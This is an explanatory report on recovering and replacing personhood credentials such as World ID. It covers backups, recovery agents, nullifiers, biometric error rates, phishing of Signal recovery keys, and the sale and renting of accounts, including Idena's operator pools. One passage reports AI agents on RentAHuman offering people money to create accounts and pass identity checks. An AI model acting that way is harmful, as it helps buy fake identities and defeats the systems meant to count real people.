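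4. It deletes the private half and uploads the sealed backup with the locked copies of that half.

On a new phone, the user logs in with any one main factor and receives the encrypted backup and a copy of its private key locked for that factor. The factor supplies the secret that unlocks the key, and the key opens the backup. Because each factor locks only this small key, the user can add another factor later without encrypting the whole backup again.

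According to Tools for Humanity's *Components & Parties*, the software firm Nethermind stores the sealed backups and locked copies but not the secrets that open them, and Tools for Humanity has no access to the running service. For people who use a login account, a third company, Turnkey, keeps the unlocking secret in protected hardware and releases it only after checking the login. Someone who broke into Nethermind's servers would find only encrypted files and some unencrypted information about which factors belong to those files.

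This separation does little against someone who takes over the user's login account. Nethermind's service and Turnkey's hardware accept the same login, so a thief who has it gets the sealed backup from one and the secret from the other. Tools for Humanity says the design is not meant to withstand this. It also excludes a compromised passkey provider, malware on the phone after recovery, and coercion, since the app has no special code that a user under threat could enter to raise an alarm. The system also cannot rotate its long-lived keys, which are the factors' secrets and the key pair that seals the backup. A user can delete the backup and make a new one, but that does not help if a thief has already opened the old one and copied the root key.

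Because one main factor is enough to regain access, each additional factor makes lockout less likely and theft more likely. Suppose that, over some years, a user has a 10% chance of losing any given factor and a thief has a 1% chance of taking it over. With one factor, the risk of lockout is 10% and the risk of theft is 1%. With two independent factors, the risks are 1% and about 2%, and with three, 0.1% and about 3%. On these numbers, a second factor is worth adding, but a third is hard to justify. Factors are not always independent, however. A passkey and an iCloud Keychain key may both sit in the same Apple account, and a user who loses that account loses both.

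Someone who has lost every main factor and every authorised device may still have the root key, for instance on the original phone after its registration has lapsed. Tools for Humanity's *Advanced Topics* describes a "reset" for this case. The app derives a special key from the root key and signs a request, and the service wipes the stored backup so that the user can make a new one. The wipe is needed because the service would otherwise reject a second backup for the same root key, but it restores nothing itself. A user who no longer has the root key can't request a reset. Removing the last main factor also deletes the backup, and the app asks for confirmation first. The backup system can't help someone who has lost the phone and every main factor, and only the issuer might be able to.

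### Attacks on recovery itself

Attackers adapted quickly to Signal's recovery key, which was introduced in September 2025. By 30 May 2026, *Signal Phishing Campaign Targets Journalists and Activists to Steal Backup Recovery Keys* (Paganini, 2026) was reporting messages from a fake "Signal Support" that warned of imminent data loss and asked users to paste the key into the chat. In late June, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed such messages to Russian intelligence services, which had previously gone after login verification codes, according to PhishFort's *Signal Recovery Key Phishing Scam*.

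The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that attackers who have the key must also take over the victim's phone number and re-register the Signal account to get the messages. It therefore advises users to turn on Registration Lock, which also requires the Signal PIN to re-register. Signal says its staff never ask for the key, but a frightened user can copy it from the app's settings menu in a few seconds. World App's backup has no such code for the user to copy.

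Phone numbers are a weak basis for account recovery. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's recovery codes. In May 2025 a US court sentenced a man to 14 months in prison for one such attack. He had used a fake identity card in a phone shop to take over the number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account. His accomplices then used the number to get into the account and post false news about Bitcoin.

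Help desks are open to the same kind of persuasion. In July 2025 Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, sued the IT company Cognizant over a damaging 2023 cyberattack, alleging that Cognizant's help desk had given a caller new passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for a narrow service, which it had performed reasonably. Whatever the court decides, the allegation is easy to believe, because Amft and colleagues found that support staff at many websites accepted a story about a backpack.

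Voice cloning especially weakens recovery through friends. Schechter and colleagues told account holders to phone their trustees because a trustee would know the voice. In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers. Blessing and colleagues warn that recovery through friends or biometrics has to keep pace with scams that imitate a voice or live video. Callers in 2009 succeeded 45% of the time without such tools, and that rate now looks like a low estimate for a well-prepared attacker. Guardians who meet the owner in person, or who call back on a number they already have, are much harder to fool, and an app can tell them to do one or the other before it shows the approval button.

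### What current rules require

The US standards agency NIST sets out how services should handle all this in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies use and many companies follow. It recognises four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the user saved at enrolment
- a code sent to an address that the user registered
- a code sent to a trusted contact
- a repeat of the original identity check

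To regain an account that normally needs two factors, the user must present two codes obtained in different ways, present one code and a factor that still works, or repeat the identity check. Most of the 26 account recoveries that Amft and colleagues completed through email alone would not meet this requirement.

To limit how long a stolen code stays useful, the rules also make codes expire after ten minutes if sent by text message or phone call and after 24 hours if sent by email. A trusted contact gets an extra day to pass a code on. Services should remind users once a year to review their contacts, which addresses the neglected lists. They must also support at least two addresses for each account and send a warning after every recovery so that the real owner can object.

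To restore access to the most strongly verified accounts, NIST requires a biometric comparison with the sample taken at the original in-person check. This route suits a personhood scheme best, because holders who have lost everything else still have their bodies. But it is awkward for an issuer that has kept no record of who holds which credential.

Warning users is just as hard. A personhood issuer may have no address for its users, and an alert sent to the app reaches only the missing phone. NIST allows the warning to go to someone the user designates, so a user could name a friend at enrolment, and the app could store the friend's address with the backup provider under a number instead of a name. That address would need the same yearly check as the guardians' addresses.

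## Replacing a lost credential without issuing a second one

Repeating the original check can show that the woman at the counter is Ana, even if she has no phone, recovery code or friend to help her. The issuer must then decide what to give her. When a customer loses a bank card, the bank cancels it and posts a new one for the same account, so the balance stays the same. Many personhood schemes have no account behind the key. Services recognise a returning person only by a code that the key produces, so if Ana gets a new key, they treat her as a new person.

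### How a false loss becomes a second vote

In the simplest designs, the holder's software makes the nullifier by hashing the private key together with the service and the action:

$$N = H(s, \text{service}, \text{action})$$

Here $s$ is the private key and $H$ is a hash function, like the one used to compute Signal's safety numbers. World's older design was of this type. In WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a developer supplies an application number and an action, and the holder's phone handles the remaining steps.

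If someone votes twice with the same key, the poll receives the same code $N$ twice and rejects the second vote. A new key $s'$ gives a new code $N'$, which the poll cannot link to $N$. The issuer can remove the old key from its list to stop further use, but a vote already cast with it stays in the count because nobody can work out from $N$ which key produced it.

A member who wants extra votes in a month-long poll can vote, falsely report his phone stolen, enrol again and vote again. If he reports $k$ false losses before the poll closes, he can cast $k+1$ votes, one with his original credential and one with each replacement. The issuer has still kept its rule, because he never had more than one valid credential at a time. But the poll needs a stricter rule of one vote per person in each counting period, which is the time over which a service allows each person one use.

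Each service sets that period itself. In an example from IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, the service includes the date in the nullifier's input, so each user can open one session a day. Short periods limit the damage from a false claim of loss, but a poll needs one period that lasts until it closes.

World, formerly Worldcoin, accepted this weakness in an earlier version. Under World ID 2.0, someone who had lost their World ID went back to an Orb, and World cancelled the old ID and issued a new one. It allowed one reset every 14 days. Worldcoin acknowledged in *World ID Reset*, a guide for developers, that the person would appear to an app as a new user and could repeat any action there. A cheat could vote four times in a 30-day poll by resetting on days 1, 15 and 29.

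The guide advised services to ask for a new proof at regular intervals. If a social network requires one every 30 days for a "verified" badge, someone who resets their credential can immediately get a badge for a second account, but only one of the two accounts can keep its badge at the next renewal. This works for badges because the service can take them away, but it does less for payments. World paid out grants of its cryptocurrency every two weeks and treated each as a separate action, so if the reset limit had been the only safeguard, a person willing to visit an Orb every two weeks could have claimed every grant twice.

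### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Why it stops the extra vote | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never enrol anyone twice | There is no second credential | People who lose their key and every backup, for good |
| Make a replacement wait until the counting period ends | The new credential cannot vote in the current poll | People with a genuine loss, who may miss a vote |
| Expire all credentials on one day | Everybody starts the new period with one new key | All holders, who must enrol again |
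| Let the issuer link old and new credentials | The holder gets the same nullifiers back | All holders, whom the issuer can now trace |
| Keep a permanent account and change only its keys | The nullifier depends on the account | All holders, who rely on whoever can restore accounts |

Refusing to replace lost credentials is the easiest rule to enforce. At the loss rates used earlier for a scheme of 18 million people, it would shut out 27,000 people a year, or about 270,000 over ten years, even if most had a working backup. That is hard to defend if the credential controls access to anything people need.

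Delay does much less harm in polls. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a copy of World's older white paper, suggests admitting only voters whose latest recovery came before voting began. If 3% of holders lose a key each year, about 0.25% do so in any 30 days, or 44,000 people out of 18 million, and those who had already voted are unaffected. The poll must accept only keys that were on the list when voting opened and are still on it when the vote is cast. If it checked only the opening list, a thief could vote with a stolen key after its owner had cancelled it.

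When each person can claim a reward only once in a lifetime, the counting period never ends, so making someone wait until it ends means refusing them. The white paper acknowledges that resets limit both one-time rewards and reputation, which needs a nullifier that lasts for years.

Fixed replacement dates prevent double voting only if each poll opens and closes between them. *Privacy-Preserving Sybil Resistance via MPC-TLS and Semaphore Proofs*, a proposal for proving anonymously that one controls a web account, would let people replace their secret only at set intervals, such as monthly. If a poll ran from mid-January to mid-February, someone could vote, replace their secret on 1 February, and vote again.

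If all credentials expire on the same day, as with the annual pseudonym parties, everyone gets a new key and services restart their counts. With 18 million holders and 540,000 lost keys a year, there are about 33 enrolments for each lost key, and someone who loses a key waits six months on average. The shared date is essential because, if each credential expired on its own date and renewal brought a new key, anyone whose renewal fell during a poll could vote twice without lying.

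An issuer that keeps a copy of each person's secret can return it after a loss, and the person's nullifiers stay the same. But the issuer can also calculate every holder's nullifier for every service and use these to track people across the internet. If the secret was stolen, the thief's copy keeps working.

IPTF's *Resilient Plural Identity* describes a way to spread that power. The applicant proves that they control a passport, national ID card or email account, and a network of servers computes a tag from that document or account, using a secret key that the applicant never learns. The servers don't learn which document or account it is. The same one always gives the same tag, so it can have only one entry on the list. But someone with two passports can get two tags, and anyone can get more by opening free email accounts.

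### An account that outlives its keys

World chose the permanent account for version 4.0 in April 2026. Coinlive, a news site, described the change as a move from a single key to a record in a public registry. World also made the protocol open source, as Axios reported, so the detailed rules are in the published code.

The registry is a program on World Chain, the project's own blockchain, that gives every account a numbered position. The accounts form a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short value. A phone can use this value to prove that an entry is on the list without revealing which one.

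An account can have up to seven keys, one for each app or device (World calls these authenticators) that may act for it. The limit is meant to keep proofs fast enough on weak devices, according to the World ID code library *world-id-primitives 0.11.0*. The registry stores a single hash of all seven slots for the proof-making keys, with a standard value in the empty ones. When the holder removes a key, its slot stays empty until a new key takes it.

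World ID's *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0* lists the changes that a holder can make. Suppose Ana's account has a key on her phone.

1. She adds a tablet. The phone signs a request with the account's position, the tablet's new key and the new hash of the whole set.
2. She buys a new phone. A request to replace a key names both the old key and the new one, so the old phone stops working for this account in the same step.
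3. She loses the tablet. Her phone signs a request to remove the tablet's key.

Each request also contains a counter value, so nobody can resubmit an old request. Replacing a key therefore takes one step, which also cancels the old key. PGP users had to replace and cancel keys separately.

The drawback is that each change appears to need only one signature, so a thief with Ana's unlocked phone could probably add a key and remove all of hers. As with backup factors, each extra device gives an attacker another way to gain access.

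### Where the nullifier comes from now

Several keys would be no use if each produced its own nullifier, because an account with seven devices would have seven votes. World therefore took the key out of the calculation. World ID's *world-id-proof 0.8.1* contains the new procedure. When Ana buys a ticket:

1. The ticket site sends a signed request with its own number, the action and an expiry time.
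2. Ana's app hashes her account's position, the site's number and the action into one value, $q$, and signs $q$ with the key on her phone.
3. The app makes a zero-knowledge proof that the signature came from one of the keys registered at that position, without revealing the position.
4. The app derives a value $P$ from $q$, raises it to a random power $\beta$, and sends $P^{\beta}$ with the proof to a group of servers.
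5. Each server holds a share of a secret number $k$ and answers with its share of the result. Once enough have answered, the app has $P^{\beta k}$. It removes $\beta$ and hashes what remains into the nullifier.

The last two steps rest on a simple identity:

$$\left(P^{\beta}\right)^{k} = P^{\beta k}, \qquad \left(P^{\beta k}\right)^{1/\beta} = P^{k}$$

Cryptographers call this an oblivious pseudorandom function, or OPRF. It is "oblivious" because $\beta$ hides $P$ from the servers. The app also checks a proof that the servers used the right $k$.

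Ana's private key only authorises the request. The nullifier depends on her account's position, the site, the action and $k$, none of which changes when she replaces her phone. Someone who falsely reports three losses and has the account restored each time still has one vote. World ID's *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* also ties longer sessions with a service to the account's position, so Ana should be able to stay logged in to a forum after replacing her phone.

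The servers are needed because a plain hash of the position would be unsafe. A private key is too long to guess, but a position is just a number in a list of some 18 million. Anyone could hash every position with the ticket site's number in seconds on a laptop and see which account bought a ticket. The secret $k$ prevents this.

In return, holders depend on the servers. If too few are running, nobody can get a new nullifier, whereas under the old design a phone could make one alone. Each request also reveals its site and action to the servers, but not who made it. If enough servers pooled their shares, they could calculate every account's nullifier for any site and match positions to visits. Identifying Ana's visits would still require knowing which position was hers.

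### The recovery agent

All these changes need a signature from a key that still works. For someone who has lost every key, version 4.0 adds a recovery agent, which World ID's *walletkit-core 0.17.1* describes as a blockchain contract that a user can name when registering. The software's defaults include an agent from Tools for Humanity, according to the change log in Worldcoin's *walletkit 0.13.0*.

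To restore an account, the agent signs a message containing the account's position and a new key. The message includes only one key, which suggests that it replaces all the old ones, including any that a thief has. World ID's code for signing requests has no separate steps for starting and cancelling a recovery, so the agent's signature seems to take effect at once. Social-recovery wallets delay the new key by at least a day and a half.

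An agent can therefore seize any account that has named it, and a thief will want to appoint one. With a few minutes on Ana's unlocked phone, a thief could name an agent of their own and use it to take the account back even after she had removed the phone's key. The change of agent, unlike recovery, does have a delay:

- A key on the account signs a request that names the new agent.
- A cooldown begins, during which a key on the account can sign a cancellation.
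- After the cooldown, anyone can submit the final step without a signature, and the new agent takes over.

Ana should remove the stolen phone's key and then cancel the request, because the final step needs no signature and the request could finish without the key. Removing the key comes first because a thief who still has a working key could start another request or cancel one of hers. This works only if she notices the request in time, and someone who opens the app once a month would miss a 14-day cooldown about half the time.

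The registry accepts any valid signature from the agent, so whoever runs the agent is responsible for the checks. A careful agent has to confirm that a living person is present, that their irises match the enrolment record, and that the account they are claiming is their own. The last check is the hardest, and an agent that skipped it would restore Ana's account for any enrolled stranger who asked.

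Somebody must therefore have kept a record linking Ana's body to her position in the registry. If the issuer stores the position next to her iris record, recovery is easy, but a leak would undo much of her privacy. Ana could instead keep the position number herself, perhaps in a drawer or with a friend, because it does not let anyone act as her. The agent would still need a way to check that the number is hers. It would be better to scramble each link with a key split among several organisations, so that together they could check one claim at a time but no single organisation could read the whole list.

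*Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes World's claim that it scans irises only to catch people who enrol twice, and notes that the project has not been consistent about this. In its older white paper, World already planned to reissue a lost World ID after a new scan, though it ruled out restoring the holder's wallet this way. It left open whether anyone could safely rebuild the lost key from the holder's biometrics. Since version 4.0, keeping one vote per person has not required rebuilding the key, because a new key produces the same nullifiers as the old one.

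The stable account changes the harm a mistake does. Under version 2.0, a false claim of loss gave the cheat an extra vote at everyone else's expense. If a recovery agent accepts a false claim, the impostor gets Ana's account. The total number of accounts stays the same, so polls remain accurate, but Ana loses her access everywhere at once. Agents should therefore be stricter than the old reset desk, and alerting a friend the owner has named, as NIST allows, would be worth the effort.

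### People who never named an agent

Naming a recovery agent is optional, and many people skip optional safety steps. Someone who has no agent and loses every key can open another account, but its position and all its nullifiers will be different. The issuer is then back to choosing between refusing a replacement credential and risking a second vote.

The issuer can at least tell whether a returning applicant is using the same account or a second one. According to World ID's *Credential*, a credential identifies its account by a disguised version of the account's position. The disguise differs between issuers, so they can't pool their records, but it should stay the same for a given account and issuer. An issuer could store this value with the enrolment record. If a returning applicant's value matches, the issuer can provide a new copy of the credential without risking a double vote. If it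 doesn't, the applicant is using a second account.

Registration should include naming an agent by default. People who decline should be asked to confirm they understand that, without an agent, they may have to wait until their old credential expires before they can replace a lost one.

### Expiry, renewal and copies

Under World's older design, a World ID was valid forever unless the project revoked it. The white paper left open whether to require repeat visits, though it proposed giving holders a period such as a year to verify again if an Orb model proved insecure. In version 4.0, the account does not expire, but each credential attached to it does.

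The rules in *Credential* distinguish renewal from re-issue. A renewal gives the holder a new credential with a later end date, like a new passport. A re-issue gives another copy to someone who has lost the file, and it must keep the original end date. Otherwise, anyone could extend a credential indefinitely by reporting it lost. Both keep the date the holder first got the credential. A service can require that date to be no earlier than a certain day, but it cannot set a latest date, so a poll can't use the date to exclude people who enrolled after the poll opened.

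World App's encrypted backup includes the credential files, so a user with a working backup should not need a re-issue. Without one, the issuer has to find the user's record again. World ID lets an issuer store private data, such as a sign-up number, in the credential for this purpose, but that data is lost with the phone.

Expiry dates also let people without a recovery agent replace a lost credential. If the issuer waits until the old credential has expired before attaching one to a new account, the person never has two valid credentials. With one-year credentials, they would wait six months on average instead of being shut out for life. A poll that runs across the changeover could still count the same person twice, and one-time rewards and bans only work if the person can still be recognized after the old credential expires.

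Expiry works only if renewal sometimes involves the person. If the app renews the credential automatically, a thief's copy will renew as reliably as the owner's, and so will the credential of someone who has died.

### Finding one person among eighteen million

Enrolment and recovery both rely on biometric matching, which can mistake two people for the same person (a false match) or fail to recognise that two samples came from the same person (a false non-match).

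At enrolment, the system compares the newcomer with everyone already on the list. The expected number of false matches is the number enrolled times the error rate for a single comparison. With 18 million people and an illustrative rate of one in ten billion, that is

$$18{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-10} = 0.0018,$$

so about one honest applicant in 556 would hear that they had already enrolled. With a billion people and the same error rate, the expected number is 0.1, and nearly one in ten would be turned away. The error rate per comparison has to fall as fast as the scheme grows just to keep the problem the same size.

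False matches accumulate as the list grows because each new person is compared with everyone already on it. A list of $n$ people therefore requires about $n^2/2$ comparisons. For 18 million people, that is 162 trillion comparisons and about 16,200 false matches.

The same arithmetic explains why a face can unlock a phone but is a poor test of uniqueness. A system that confused one pair of faces in a million would work very well on a phone, which compares the user with one stored face. If the system had to compare each newcomer with 18 million people, it would produce 18 false matches per newcomer on average. WorldDAO says this is why World uses irises to check uniqueness and faces only to confirm that the person using a credential is its holder.

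A newcomer whom the system falsely matches to an existing user has no old account to recover and no way to prove that she never had one. She needs a second test that does not make the same mistake. A reviewer could compare face pictures, for example, if the issuer had kept any. An issuer that deletes everything but the iris codes protects its users' privacy but also removes the evidence that could clear her.

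Searching the whole list to recover an account risks giving the claimant a stranger's account. If 27,000 people a year needed to recover an account, these searches would turn up about 49 wrong candidates alongside the right ones. If claimants give their account number first, the system makes only one comparison per claimant, and a random stranger has a one in ten billion chance of passing. This is the best reason to have people write down their account number, even if it seems to have no use.

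A false non-match can give someone who is already enrolled a second account. If the system fails to recognise 1% of enrolled people, one cheat in a hundred succeeds on the first try. The rate for cheats is probably higher than the rate measured on cooperative people, since a cheat can squint, look away or wear patterned contact lenses. The Orb has several sensors to detect such tricks. Each failed attempt also matches the cheat's existing record, so the system can count attempts and block the cheat after a few.

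If designers require a closer match before the system rejects someone as a duplicate, it turns away fewer honest newcomers but lets through more people who have enrolled before. Reducing both errors requires sharper images or more features to compare, because adjusting the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

### When eyes and faces change

Irises change much less than faces do, but disease, injury and some kinds of surgery can alter them. If Ana's irises no longer match her record, a system that relies on the body alone will tend to treat her as a new person. She could get a second account without any deceit, but the recovery agent would refuse to restore her first one.

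Scanning both eyes helps if only one has changed. Accepting a match on either eye roughly doubles the false matches, because the system makes two comparisons per person. If the system requires both eyes to match, an injury to one is enough to defeat the check. It could instead treat a match on either eye as a possible duplicate and ask for more evidence before deciding.

Regular visits keep the record up to date. When Ana renews at an Orb, she still has her key, so a match on one eye plus a signature from her account should be enough to store a new iris code. If she waits until she has also lost her phone, she can identify herself only by her changed eyes. An issuer could let people report an eye operation beforehand and come in while their old record still matches.

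The face check relies on the Orb's reference picture, so it will fail more often as the holder ages. The app cannot replace that picture with the latest selfie, because a thief with the phone could then substitute another face, either at once or gradually. A new picture has to come from an Orb, or from an issuer that checks the person just as carefully, so the face check is another reason for renewals.

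A renewed passport often has a new number, so an issuer that checks uniqueness by passport number will count the same person again whenever the number changes. People may also change their names or hold two valid passports because they have two nationalities. A national tax or identity number that stays the same for life is safer, where one exists, but the issuer then depends on the state to correct any duplicates in the state's records.

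## Preventing theft, sale and lending of a credential

A scheme that never enrolled anyone twice would still miscount people if one person could use another's credential. Some holders lose control of theirs because somebody tricks them, infects their phone or threatens them. Others sell it, rent it out, or let a grandson use it because he looks after the phone. The verifier receives the same valid proof in every case. A phished holder would use any protection the app offered, but a seller will help the buyer get around it, so a defence that works well against theft may do nothing to stop a sale.

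### Phishing that steals no key

Signal users can link a laptop to their account by scanning a QR code on its screen with their phone, after which both devices receive their messages. Google warned in 2025 that groups aligned with Russia were abusing this feature to link their own devices to other people's accounts. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), attackers had got into thousands of accounts by March 2026. Their targets included US officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists.

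The alert describes two methods, neither of which breaks Signal's encryption. In the first, the attackers pose as a contact and send a link or QR code that adds their device to the victim's account. The victim keeps using the account, which the attackers can now read. In the second, a fake support account asks for the login code and PIN, and the victim loses the account. One of the fake messages asks for a code and adds, "Don't tell anyone the code. Not even Signal employees."

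A personhood account that accepts several devices has the same weak point. If Ana approves a stranger's phone as one of her seven keys, the stranger can vote and buy tickets as her, and she may not find out until a site turns her away. She could check her list of devices, as Signal users can, but she has no reason to.

Signal changed its apps to make the trick harder after the 2025 attacks, and Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes further protections in May 2026. A warning shown when someone links a device is more likely to work than the safety number notices, because people link devices too rarely to have learned to ignore it. However, many of the victims thought they were following Signal's own instructions, and they may see a warning as just another step in the process.

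Checks are safer when they don't rely on the user's judgement. When someone uses a passkey on their phone to log in on a computer, the two devices must be within Bluetooth range, so a QR code emailed from another country does not work. A personhood app could require the same proximity before adding a device. It could also make a new device wait a few days before it can prove anything, as World's registry delays a change of recovery agent.

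CERT.AZ, Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, advises anyone who has given away their Signal backup recovery key to create a new one immediately. A leaked personhood key needs replacing just as quickly.

Thefts from crypto wallets are much more common. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, with at least 80,000 victims and losses of $713 million, or roughly $4,500 per theft. Nobody knows how many people keep their own keys, so we can't calculate a theft rate. The losses do show what sums attract thieves, and a personhood credential brings in far less. At current prices, most attackers would find it easier to buy a credential than to steal one.

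### What a World account sells for

In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company said that the buyers were getting verified World IDs, which had gone to a third party's app, and not iris scans. By that account, the Orb scanned the seller's eyes, but the credential went to a phone that someone else controlled. Such a seller never has the key, so the app's protections work for the buyer.

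Three years later the asking price was much lower. CoinGape reports that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto fraud, published a screenshot of verified accounts on offer from $0.50 each. Basu (2026) covered the allegation on 28 April in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*. The screenshot is weak evidence, since it does not show that anyone paid or that the accounts worked. But the price is not out of line with those of other ready-made accounts. *SecuritySnack*, a survey by the security firm DomainTools of shops that sell such accounts, found Gmail accounts from about $1.37.

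Buyers also advertise. In February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job offers from RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. About a third were posted through channels meant for software. One poster offered $12 to $15 for each new Gmail and Google Voice account, and others offered $3 to $5 for registering with a crypto exchange and passing its identity check. For a verified account with a US financial platform, $150 was offered, and 35 people applied. The prices seem to depend more on what the buyer could do with the account than on the work involved. These are also offered prices, and the posters had filled few of the places.

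### Why an idle credential is cheap

A holder who thinks only of money will sell when

$$P > n \times v + L,$$

where $P$ is the price on offer, $n$ the number of times the holder still expects to use the credential, $v$ what each use is worth to them, and $L$ whatever else they risk by parting with it.

Most holders would give up little by selling their credential, because they rarely use it. World ID users have used theirs only about eight times each, according to figures from Biometric Update. If each use saves the holder a CAPTCHA they would pay ten cents to avoid, eight more uses are worth 80 cents. Someone who expects to use the credential only twice would gain by selling it for 50 cents. But a holder who needs it every week for something worth a dollar would give up $52 a year.

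A buyer can do much more with a credential than its owner can, because it counts once at every service that accepts it and most owners visit only a few of them. If a credential is worth 20 cents to its owner and a spammer can earn five cents with it at each of 200 services, any price between 20 cents and $10 benefits both. With millions of idle credentials available, competition among sellers should push the price towards the bottom of that range.

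An owner gives up even less by renting out a credential. Ana loses nothing by letting a tout use her place in a ticket sale for a band she dislikes, because she would never have used that nullifier and she keeps the credential for everything else.

Money rewards do not discourage sales, because a buyer can collect them as easily as the owner can. Benefits that only the owner can enjoy, such as access to their own accounts or a reputation they have built, raise $n \times v$. A scheme that attracts people mainly with free coins gives them little reason to keep the credential after they enrol.

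These prices set the cost of an attack. Buying 2,000 extra votes to swing a poll would cost $1,000 at 50 cents each and $60,000 at the 2023 price of $30. A poll about a forum's rules may be safe at either price, but a poll that allocates a large budget is not safe even at $30.

Limiting how often a credential works also limits what a renter can sell. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes that an issuer check a person's EU digital identity wallet once per period and sign a fixed number of anonymous tokens, which the person's browser spends at websites, one per session. The number of visitors that one person can appear to be on a site in that period, $N$, then satisfies

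$$N \le \sum_i k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of tokens from each issuer that the site accepts. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives out ten tokens, a renter can supply at most 30 sessions there. With one issuer and one token, the renter and the customer cannot both visit.

Porcelli's design lets owners have a program use their tokens, and a site cannot tell such a token from a rented one. With today's wallets, users can also get around the limit on tokens, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that a user can delete and replace. Even when the limit holds, owners give up nothing by renting out tokens for sites they would never have visited.

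### Idena, where operators rented people

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, had stronger protection against sales than any other scheme with a published record. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same hour and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Few people could do this for more than one account at a time, though a handful seem to have managed two or three. Members who passed earned coins, 20% of which the system locked in the account. Anyone with the private key could withdraw the locked coins, and doing so cancelled the account's verified status.

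The locked coins made an account a bad purchase because a seller who had kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's money and then empty the account. The buyer would also have needed a person to take the next test. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that up to May 2022 these rules discouraged trade in accounts and the puzzles kept bots out.

Operators hired people to take Idena's tests. Groups of accounts began sending their coins to a single address at the same time. Modified copies of Idena's software hid the private key from the person using them. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people, whom the operator paid in local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts, and an operator in Egypt shared images of children taking the tests.

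Pool operators profited from the difference between the reward and the local wage. The median reward was $14 per round for about half an hour's work, while the typical Indonesian earned 72 cents an hour. An operator with 1,400 accounts who paid that wage could have kept around $19,000 per round, before the cost of recruiting people and running computers. When the coin's price fell and a round paid only $2, the margin was much smaller, but pools kept growing.

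Idena tried to reach the hired members by putting notices on the puzzle screens, but few responded. In March 2021 it allowed accounts to join a pool openly. Members could leave the technical work to an operator without giving up their keys, and each pool got a single vote. Nearly all the growth after that was in large pools. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts made up 61% of the network, and accounts on their own made up 27%.

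Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that somebody other than the members held the keys, such as many accounts acting within moments of each other and passing their coins to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some shared an owner, leaving 23 separate operators. These controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled 19%. The study did not examine 84 pools of intermediate size, which contained about a fifth of the accounts.

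The ledger is good evidence that operators had the keys. It is less certain that members misunderstood the arrangement, because the study's evidence for this is mainly the lack of complaints, advertisements and lawsuits. Some members may have been content to let somebody else do the work. This hardly matters for counting people, since one operator directed hundreds of accounts either way. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman owned its coins, so both had reason to play down the problem they reported.

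Idena paid participants and expected them to keep a computer running, and operators took advantage of both. A scheme that only lets people into a forum would attract fewer operators. Idena limited the damage by giving each pool a single vote, which left accounts outside pools with 89% of the votes. But this worked only because operators preferred the savings from running an open pool to the extra votes they could have had by hiding it.

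Pools with fewer than 15 accounts, which the study treats as families, held about 12% of the network. They kept an average of about 1,600 coins per member, compared with 64 in the large pools the study examined, so the money probably stayed with the members. A daughter who runs her parents' accounts as well as her own is helping them, but she still casts three votes in a poll.

### Calling people back

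Idena made its members come back every few weeks, which is more than most people would put up with. A yearly visit is more realistic. It would end a thief's access if it also cancelled every old key. A purchased credential would expire unless the buyer could find the seller again and pay for another visit.

If each yearly visit takes two hours, including travel, an operator would have to pay about $1.44 per account each year in Indonesia and $4.36 in Russia, at the wages in Ohlhaver and colleagues' study. That is several times the price of a 50-cent account, but still cheap. Meanwhile, 18 million honest holders would spend 36 million hours a year on visits, the working time of about 18,000 full-time employees. Stopping rentals does not justify yearly visits on its own, but they are worth requiring if they also keep the face and iris records up to date.

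### Locking the key inside the phone

Most recent phones have a secure chip that can create a private key and sign with it but will not release it. A thief cannot talk the owner into reading out the key, and a virus cannot copy it.

Locking keys in a chip would have done little to stop the Signal attackers, who got victims to approve a new device. A locked key can do that as well as any other key. A virus can likewise wait until the owner unlocks the phone and then request signatures from the chip. The thieves who robbed the crypto exchange Bybit in 2025 altered the web page on which staff approved a transfer. The staff signed the transfer with hardware wallets, so the thieves didn't need to copy their keys.

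The lock mainly makes a credential more expensive to buy, because the buyer now needs the phone as well. Even a cheap phone costs tens of dollars, so the lock would end sales at 50 cents if each phone could hold only one credential. The lock doesn't stop a seller from keeping the phone and sending proofs on request.

Requiring the phone's own face unlock gives limited protection. Ping Identity's *Why Facial Biometrics Are Critical to High Assurance Identity Verification* points out that the phone only checks for faces its users have enrolled, and that anyone who knows the PIN can add another. Ping Identity sells a competing kind of check, but the point is right. An app can close part of this gap, since both iPhones and Android phones can delete a key as soon as somebody enrols a new face or fingerprint. A buyer who enrols their own face then loses the credential, but so does an honest owner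 who adds a second finger after cutting the first.

### Checking the face at each use

To deter misuse of credentials, World uses its app's own face check instead of the phone's. Haig, in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*, reports that the company began testing this check, called Face Auth, in September 2024 to curb the sale and theft of World IDs. The app compares a selfie with the Orb's reference picture, which is stored on the phone. According to the company's announcement in The Manila Times (2024), the whole comparison takes place on the phone.

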